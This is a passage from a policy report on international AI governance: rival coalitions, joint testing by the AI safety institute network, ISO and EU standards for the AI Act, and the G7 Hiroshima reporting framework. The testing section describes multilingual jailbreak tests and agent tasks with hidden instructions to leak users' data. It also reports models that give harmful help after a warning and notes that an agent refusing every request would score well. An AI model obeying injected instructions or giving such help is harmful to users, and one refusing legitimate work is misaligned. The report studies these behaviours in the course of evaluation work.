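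Membership is a poor guide to how deep the split is. Pax Silica's signatories are 24 states and the EU, and only one of those states is also among WAICO's 29 members. If both coalitions had picked members at random from the 193 UN members, about 3.6 states (24 × 29 / 193) would belong to both. An overlap of one is low, but not low enough to prove that the world has divided into two camps. About 140 states belong to neither coalition.

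Yurieva observes that the coalitions also deal with different things, the American one with organising infrastructure and the Chinese one with organising governance. They have not yet issued competing rules for the same matter, so under a strict definition they have not added to fragmentation. Yurieva still sees international institutions moving apart, and she expects the EU to stay in Pax Silica while continuing with its own AI regulation. A company selling in Europe would then still be subject to the AI Act.

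Pax Silica and WAICO have therefore mostly formalised an existing split. The draft letter is the main exception, because it would take away an option that Kazakhstan still has and other countries might want. A shared export control list would affect companies more, and the San Francisco working groups are the most likely to produce one.

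## The international network of AI safety institutes

Pax Silica and WAICO have no technical standards yet, but another group of governments has spent two years working on how to test AI models so that testers in different countries get comparable results. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. All but Canada, France and Kenya have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

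Each member sends a government body that tests AI models or studies how to test them. The United States sends the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, and the EU sends its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act. These bodies run joint tests, translate test questions, check one another's results and write guidance, but the network doesn't approve models for sale. Companies and researchers attend some of the workshops, but the members are all governments, so the network is an intergovernmental coalition.

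Comparable results would help a developer that has to satisfy several authorities. But an authority has little reason to accept a foreign test if its own institute would have scored the same model differently.

### Why the same model gets different scores

A tester first picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The tester then writes instructions for the model, decides how long its answers may be and how much randomness to allow, and marks the answers, usually with a program. A different choice at any of these steps can change the score.

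In the network's first exercise, three institutes got different scores when testing the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024, and published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean, although all three institutes had shown it eight worked examples and let it reason step by step.

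The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way a program picked the final answer out of the text. A correct solution counts as wrong if the text stops too early or the program picks the wrong number. After the institutes fixed these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%.

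The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, to see whether the model makes one up. The score is called F1 and combines precision (P), the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "10 November" and the model replies "on 10 November 2020". The reply contains both correct words, so R = 1, but they make up only half of it, so P = 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. A prompt that asks for short answers can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

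The US institute wrote detailed instructions for this benchmark and got 82.7. Singapore's institute gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while the UK's gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. None of these scores is wrong. The US score is closer to the best the model can do, and the UK score is perhaps closer to what a casual user would get. Debugging can't remove a difference like this, so the institutes documented their choices and looked at the range of results across prompts.

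### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises. The table sets out who led them and what they found.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges and two in the cybersecurity tests |
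| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Main measures | Correct answers, F1 | Acceptable answers, disagreement between human and AI markers | Pass rate, discrepancy rate, success on hacking tasks |
| Main results | 94.8–96.4% on GSM8K after debugging, 73.3–82.7 on SQuAD2.0 | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's; up to 18.9% disagreement | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23%; 15–41% disagreement |

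*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Members translated up to 699 prompts into each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A third AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language marked it again. Answers in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

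The AI marker disagreed with the human ones most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). A common reason was that the model began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair, the model explained what a test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI marker accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

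Differences in local law also made a common test harder. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to be malicious were not malicious in that context. Two countries using the same prompts and model could therefore reasonably disagree about which answers were safe.

Members applied lessons from the first exercise to the cybersecurity tests by agreeing on prompts and software before starting, which sped up the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The UK ran Mistral Large through 800 attempts at hacking tasks in English and Korean and 130,000 attempts on a French benchmark.

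### How to score an agent

In July 2025 the network moved on to agents, which are models that use tools such as email or file search to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results. Each agent got 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools so that nothing harmful could really happen. The tasks were of three kinds:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
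- In 38 tasks the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed and the agent had not simply refused the user's request.
- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

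The pass rate is the share of tasks that human markers passed. It ranged across languages from 33% to 57% for the larger agent and from 14% to 35% for the smaller one.

These figures are hard to interpret because an agent passes some tasks by refusing and others by complying. An agent that refused every request would pass all 93 harmful tasks and fail the other 63, for a pass rate of 93/156, or about 60%. That is higher than either model's pass rate in any language, even though the agent would be useless. The French team recommended separate pass rates for the three kinds of task, which would make such an agent easy to identify.

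The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks that an AI judge passes and a human marker fails, or the reverse, out of all the tasks the human could mark. It has to be counted task by task because overall pass rates don't determine it, as the Japanese team's results for one agent show. The agent worked in English on 25 tasks with hidden instructions to leak private information. Human markers passed 21 of its attempts (84%), while an AI judge passed 7 (28%). They must have disagreed on at least 14 tasks (56%), but if the judge's seven passes included all four tasks that the humans failed, they disagreed on 22 (88%).

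The same judge and the humans each passed 68% of the 25 vague requests. They may have passed different ones, so the equal rates don't establish that they agreed.

Across the whole exercise, the better judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, but human markers failed it for having started the task.

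An agent can also seem safe because it lacks skill. Canada's team found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that they didn't know Farsi well enough to follow them. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

### What changed when the settings changed

The cybersecurity part of the exercise tested the settings themselves. The UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks). They gave each model ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They then changed one setting at a time.

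| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls randomness | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token budget | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per puzzle | From 5 to 10 | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Instructions | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
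| Tools | Without the Python tool or the command-line tools | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |

Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for Model E. This may not reflect a real difference between the models, because the testers had capped Model F's randomness in other ways. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models' names.) The choice of benchmark mattered much more than any setting. With standard instructions, Model E succeeded in about 67% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench.

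Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, blocked internet access or similar faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A second institute that fixed these faults before testing would probably have reported higher scores.

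### Who designs the tests and who runs them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines how the members divided this work, using 29 records of what each institute did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its main tests every time. Singapore and the UK had a leading role in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU in one each. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them.

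Kenya's role still grew. In February 2025 its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and by July they were also writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring method. Adan and colleagues distinguish between authority over what a test contains and authority over the computers, models and money needed to run it. Kenya gained some authority over the content, but no documented authority over those resources.

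National income can't be the whole explanation, because Canada's position was similar. Both countries may also have chosen to specialise, and the published reports may leave out some of their work. Still, the arrangement gave the people best able to notice the AI judges' mistakes little control over how the judges worked. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India has no institute in the network.

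The two main testing programs, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, are open source, so software is unlikely to stop a member from repeating a test. A lack of computing power or direct access to models is a more likely obstacle. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get both and lead at least one part of each exercise.

The United States is missing from the list of participants in the July 2025 exercise, and the report gives no reason. The US role had already shrunk in February to commenting on the cybersecurity analysis. The testers still used a version of the Cybench puzzles from CAISI, the US center.

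### A new name and a common method

The United States took a central role again in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and narrowed its work to the science of testing. These changes may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the US government's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The UK became the network's coordinator for 2026.

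UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. Some of the points, such as having a clear objective, are hard to disagree with. Under the more demanding points, testers should estimate uncertainty, explain what they did to get the best out of a model, and consider different languages and cultures. The members could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. This may be the most important gap for companies, because a common template would reduce their paperwork even if every authority kept its own rules.

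More detailed guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for independent testers who use existing benchmarks and let a program or an AI model mark the answers. It recommends dividing a benchmark's questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out
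- 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until they have finished tuning

Without this separation, testers could keep adjusting a prompt until it suited the questions they report on, and the score would be too high. But dividing a small benchmark makes the score less precise. A tester might split 100 questions into sets of 3, 75 and 22. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error on 22 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 22), or about 8.5 percentage points. That is more than the original gap between Singapore and the United States on GSM8K. The network calls the percentages for the split a rule of thumb.

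The guide also addresses the problem that SQuAD2.0 exposed. Testers who compare models should mark answers by the same criteria, but they may use different prompts if they want to see the best each model can do. Two institutes could both follow the guide and still publish different scores for the same model, but a third could work out why, because both would have recorded the model version, prompts, settings and full transcripts.

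Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide follows the first two parts but omits the interpretation of results. It takes its three design principles (comparability, resemblance to real use, and cost control) from the draft and refers readers there for more detail on prompts, settings and code. The network mainly adds advice for independent testers on bringing out a model's full abilities, which draws on earlier British work.

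In a footnote, the network points out that an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice requires developers' model evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). The guide would help a tester with all three, but the network does not promise that following it would satisfy the Code.

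It doesn't cover agents in any depth, and it leaves out red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. These omissions are large, because a model's score on a set of questions is little evidence of whether the model will leak a password when it has access to someone's email. The network's own July 2025 exercise tested for this kind of leak. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

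### Do regulators use it?

The guide does not name any regulator that requires its method or any contract that refers to it. NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary too, although NIST hopes that better tests will inform decisions about which AI systems to buy. When members published the February 2025 results, they warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the purpose of that exercise as better and more consistent testing, and mentions no regulatory use.

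A regulator or a large customer could still adopt the method without the network's involvement. This would most likely happen through the Code of Practice, because it already requires reproducible tests and the EU belongs to the network. A developer could follow the guide for its European evaluations and show the same results in California and New York, though each authority could still ask for something else.

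On the convergence scale, the network has clearly reached step 2, because the guide has a shared glossary. For automated tests, it has also partly reached step 4, with a common procedure that still lets testers choose different benchmarks and prompts. It has not reached step 5, since no member has promised to accept another's results.

The joint exercises are good evidence that the network changed what its members did. Singapore corrected its GSM8K score because it could compare code with two other institutes, and all the members then agreed on their cybersecurity settings in advance. The written guide is weaker evidence, because NIST observed in February that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts. The network may therefore have spread an American approach more than it reconciled rival ones.

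NIST has also kept developing methods outside the network. In August 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage process for organisations to build their own tests. The network's guide covers only existing benchmarks, so the two don't conflict. But if many organisations design tests around their own needs, their results will be harder to compare.

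China is not a member of the network. The Chinese research academy's July 2026 invitation to pool evaluation methods has not yet produced a rival test. The two efforts could overlap, because the network's guide and main software are public. Chinese chip companies have already used the UCIe specification without joining its consortium. A formal merger is less likely while the United States regards the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

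Even two separate sets of benchmarks would burden developers less than two chiplet interfaces do, because a developer can run both sets on the same model without redesigning it. The burden would grow if each side wanted its own human graders or access to a model before its release.

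## ISO standards and Europe's standards for the AI Act

China does not belong to the AI institute network, but it has a vote in SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The EU could have accepted that standard as a way to comply with part of the AI Act. Instead it asked European standards bodies to write a separate one, which gained legal effect in October 2026.

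### Who votes in SC 42

SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee for information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and DIN for Germany. They send experts, many of whom work for companies, universities or government agencies. Each member country has one vote, including the EU states that join, but the EU itself has none. ISO lists other organisations that take part without voting, among them the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). This mix makes SC 42 a multi-stakeholder coalition, even though only the national bodies decide.

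A working group writes a draft, the national bodies comment, and the editor revises the text until no important party still has a sustained objection to anything substantial. ISO and IEC call this consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. The national bodies then vote. Excluding abstentions, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

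In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. If only the 31 had voted on a draft, eight votes against (about 26%) would have blocked it, even with the other 23 in favour. Eight European countries could therefore have blocked a draft together, while neither China nor the United States could have done so alone.

The drafters settle most of a standard's content before the vote, so committee posts indicate influence better than votes do, though still only roughly. The table counts these posts using JTC 1's records.

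| Country or region | Officers, November 2024 | Projects edited, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK and Switzerland | 7 | 8 |
| United States | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 11 |

Europeans had the most posts on both counts. The United States had no editors in the 2020 list, but ANSI runs the secretariat and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee from the start. His term runs until the end of 2027. A Chinese convenor, Ning Sun, leads one of the five main working groups, and the other four have convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan. These counts don't support the idea that China controls the committee, but they may understate China's part because they leave out how many experts each country sends and how often the committee accepts their proposals.

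### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

SC 42 set up an advisory group on AI management systems in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It uses the same template as ISO/IEC 27001, the management standard for information security, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has to:

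- decide which departments and AI systems it will cover
- write a policy on AI and make named people responsible for it
- assess its risks, and the possible effects of its AI systems on people and society
- choose controls, and justify leaving out any that the standard suggests
- audit itself and correct the faults it finds

Certification is optional. An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks.

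The certificate is good evidence that someone is responsible for AI risks and that a process exists for dealing with them. It doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate or safe, because the auditor examines the organisation rather than the product. A large company can also certify just one department. In October 2022 SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on a proposal for another standard, this one for auditors, which should make certificates from different auditors easier to compare.

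### Why the EU asked its own bodies

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of the three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). It checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. Authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must show that it meets the requirements.

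ISO and IEC are not among the recognised bodies, and they have less power over their members than CEN and CENELEC do. The members of CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, must adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft for the AI Act, mentions the members' national adoption duties on its cover. ISO's members have no such obligation. A European standard can therefore reach step 6 of the convergence scale within Europe by replacing conflicting national standards, while an ISO standard can do so only if each country chooses to adopt it.

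CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent its first request for standards in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 to match the final law. The request covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. More than 1,000 experts have contributed through five working groups and national bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

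### Two meanings of risk

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation's objectives | The probability and severity of harm |
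| Main concern | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The organisation, by its own criteria | The provider, within limits set by law and subject to review by authorities |
| What the assessment covers | The organisation's management system | Each high-risk AI system, as well as the provider's quality management |
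| Status | Voluntary | Mandatory once the duties apply |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a fault makes it wrongly reject 200 older people out of 10,000 applicants. Few of them will find out, so the company expects only two complaints, at €20,000 each. Repairing the fault would cost €100,000. If the company's criteria counted only its own losses, it would leave the fault alone and save €60,000. Under the AI Act, the harm to all 200 applicants counts, even if few of them complain.

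The contrast is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI systems affect people. An auditor would expect the company to have considered the rejected applicants. But the company still sets its own criteria for which risks to accept, and the authorities can't tell from a certificate whether those criteria would satisfy European law.

ISO and IEC's Guide 51, which is for committees that write safety standards, defines risk in a way close to the AI Act's definition. The conflict is therefore with the template for management standards, not with international standards in general.

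A second gap is in legal compliance. Article 17 requires a strategy for it, including the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must undergo before sale. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 has an equivalent, according to a comparison by BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body. The omission was deliberate. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* explains that ISO/IEC guidelines prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade. Ethics and fundamental rights are instead covered in technical reports, which contain no requirements. The rule makes it easier for countries with different laws to agree on a standard, but it leaves out much of what a European provider has to prove.

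### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

European committees can adopt an international text, or develop one jointly with the international body and vote on it in parallel. Two technical cooperation agreements provide for this. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991, and IEC and CENELEC signed the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) refers to both agreements.

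JTC 21 has used both routes. By late 2025 it had published 15 standards and had 25 projects under way. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that the published standards included ISO/IEC texts. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in 2021 and formed a group in 2022 to consider joint projects. One joint project is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the logs an AI system keeps of its own operation.

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The British edition is labelled BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, where "EN" stands for a European standard. But a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act unless the Commission also cites the standard in the Official Journal.

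The agreements provided a procedure for sharing a text but didn't determine its content. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith, who convenes one of SC 42's joint working groups, called it "home-grown" and observed that it had overtaken ISO/IEC 24970 and reached public consultation first. He doesn't say why ISO/IEC 24970, the joint text, was slower, but it needed approval from two committees instead of one.

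### EN 18286 and the delayed duties

JTC 21 missed the 30 April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's first request. In February 2025, Commission officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

EN 18286 went out for consultation in October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and the standard appeared in July, more than a year after the original deadline. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

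EN 18286 gives providers a clearer way to comply with Article 17, but a provider can have good quality management and still sell an inaccurate system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying the standard "changes everything". In July, CEN-CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as future parts of the set.

The duties that EN 18286 supports were no longer imminent by the time the standard had legal effect. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission had proposed a package to simplify digital rules. The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

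| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The regulation also cites member states' slow progress in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. Finished standards would have been of limited use to a company that needed an outside assessment if no assessor was ready.

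Some products may be exempt from the duties for much longer than 16 months. A provider that first sells a type of high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling it under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without meeting the new requirements.

The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws, so that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests and paperwork. If JTC 21 and the committees for each industry manage to write them, these standards would reduce fragmentation within the EU's own rules, which ISO/IEC 42001 was not designed to do.

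### Industry influence, secrecy and speed

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated work on the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

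The Commission replied that writing AI standards requires people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are also the main users of the standards. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this participation, including through an average of €1.37 million a year for ANEC's work on all kinds of standards.

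The survey doesn't establish whether large companies dominate the work. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on the experts' interests, the membership list doesn't give their employers, and the survey results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open. This secrecy makes dominance hard to rule out. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since an employee whose company pays for months of drafting can do more than a volunteer who attends occasionally.

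The Commission has a better case against copying the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude people who work for AI providers, and with them much of the necessary expertise. But disclosing where the experts work would not exclude anyone, so this is no reason to hide it. The obstacle to disclosure is CEN and CENELEC's own code of conduct, under which participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from meetings, unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent.

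Public access to the standards is a separate dispute. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards to fund their work. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling covers only cited standards, not drafts or minutes. By that reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 only in October 2026, too late to influence the text. Anyone could comment on the draft during the public consultation, but not on the discussions that shaped it.

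The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in November 2026, finding no maladministration by the Commission but asking it to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed. The Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The other common objection is that the procedure is too slow. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took about three years from the first request. By that measure, JTC 21 was fairly quick, and the original deadline of about two years was unrealistic for a new field where the law was still changing. Companies still had to prepare for their duties without knowing what the standards would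 contain.

The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so because it valued the agreement of industry and society on the technical content, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Common specifications might have arrived sooner, but they would have bypassed the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements and made Europe less likely to share its text with other countries.

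### The remaining distance

SC 42 did not prevent Europe from writing its own AI rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act more than two years before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. At most, an international standard could have become the accepted way to meet the Act's requirements.

China's membership does not seem to be why this failed for Article 17. The Commission objected to the standard's purpose and its concept of risk, both of which follow largely from a template that ISO uses for many subjects. A committee without China would have had the same trouble if it had used that template and avoided the subject of legal compliance. European governments may also have had political reasons to prefer their own standards bodies, but the EU has relied on those bodies for product laws since long before China became a rival in AI.

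SC 42 did bring international and European standards closer together. JTC 21 could adopt international texts on AI, including the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, so the two committees have reached step 2 on the convergence scale. For management systems they are at step 3. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their management system to their obligations under the AI Act. A Chinese or American company could keep its staff training, document control and internal audits, then add a legal compliance strategy and the checks on each high-risk system. Logging could reach step 4 if both sides approve ISO/IEC 24970, and the Commission could then cite it.

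It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Europeans edited eight of the 11 SC 42 projects in the 2020 list, before JTC 21 existed, so Europe was partly borrowing texts its own experts had edited. But without SC 42, those experts would have had less reason to agree on terms with Chinese, American and Japanese colleagues first. JTC 21 would probably have written its own vocabulary, and foreign companies would have had to learn another set of definitions.

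The European standard is also spreading beyond the countries where the AI Act applies. The UK has left the EU, but BSI remains a member of CEN and CENELEC and published EN 18286 as a British standard in July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). British companies don't have to use it at home, but those that sell to the EU can work from the same text as their European competitors.

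The Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform standard-setting might bring the two sets of standards closer. It would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions. An ISO/IEC standard might then be easier to use for complying with EU law, but it would still have to address harm to people as the AI Act requires.

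## Middle powers as organisers: Japan's reporting framework and Singapore's mapping of rulebooks

The EU's standards spread because companies that sell there have to comply with its law. Japan and Singapore have smaller markets and few binding rules on AI, so they rely more on persuading others to share methods. During its G7 presidency in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a common questionnaire on how companies manage the risks of AI. Singapore has matched its testing framework, item by item, to an American framework and an international standard. Both approaches leave national rules unchanged.

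### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Under the code's 11 actions, developers should:

- assess and reduce risks before and after release
- look for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use
- publish what each system can and can't do
- share information about incidents
- publish their policies on governance and risk
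- protect their models from theft and tampering
- help people to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
- do research on reducing risks to safety, security and society
- build AI for problems such as climate change and global health
- support international technical standards
- protect personal data and intellectual property

Some of these are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company has published a system's limits, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had neglected global health.

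For more than a year, nobody monitored whether companies followed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that the G7, under Italy's presidency, called on the OECD to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and opened it to all developers in February 2025.

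The questions follow the 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Developers mostly answer with descriptions. They explain how they identify risks, for example, but don't have to reach a particular score on a test, so two developers can answer in full even if one tests its models for months and the other for a day. The OECD publishes the answers, so customers and researchers can compare the companies' methods, but not how safe their models are.

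The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit group, also counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, so the total seems not to have grown since. The companies that volunteered probably already had practices worth describing, so their reports are weak evidence that the code changed what anyone did.

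### The May 2026 update

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out on 28 May 2026, at an event in Paris during France's G7 presidency. The OECD (2026) had tested it with organisations from seven countries. It is simpler and has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that only use AI. It also covers AI agents, and respondents can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them.

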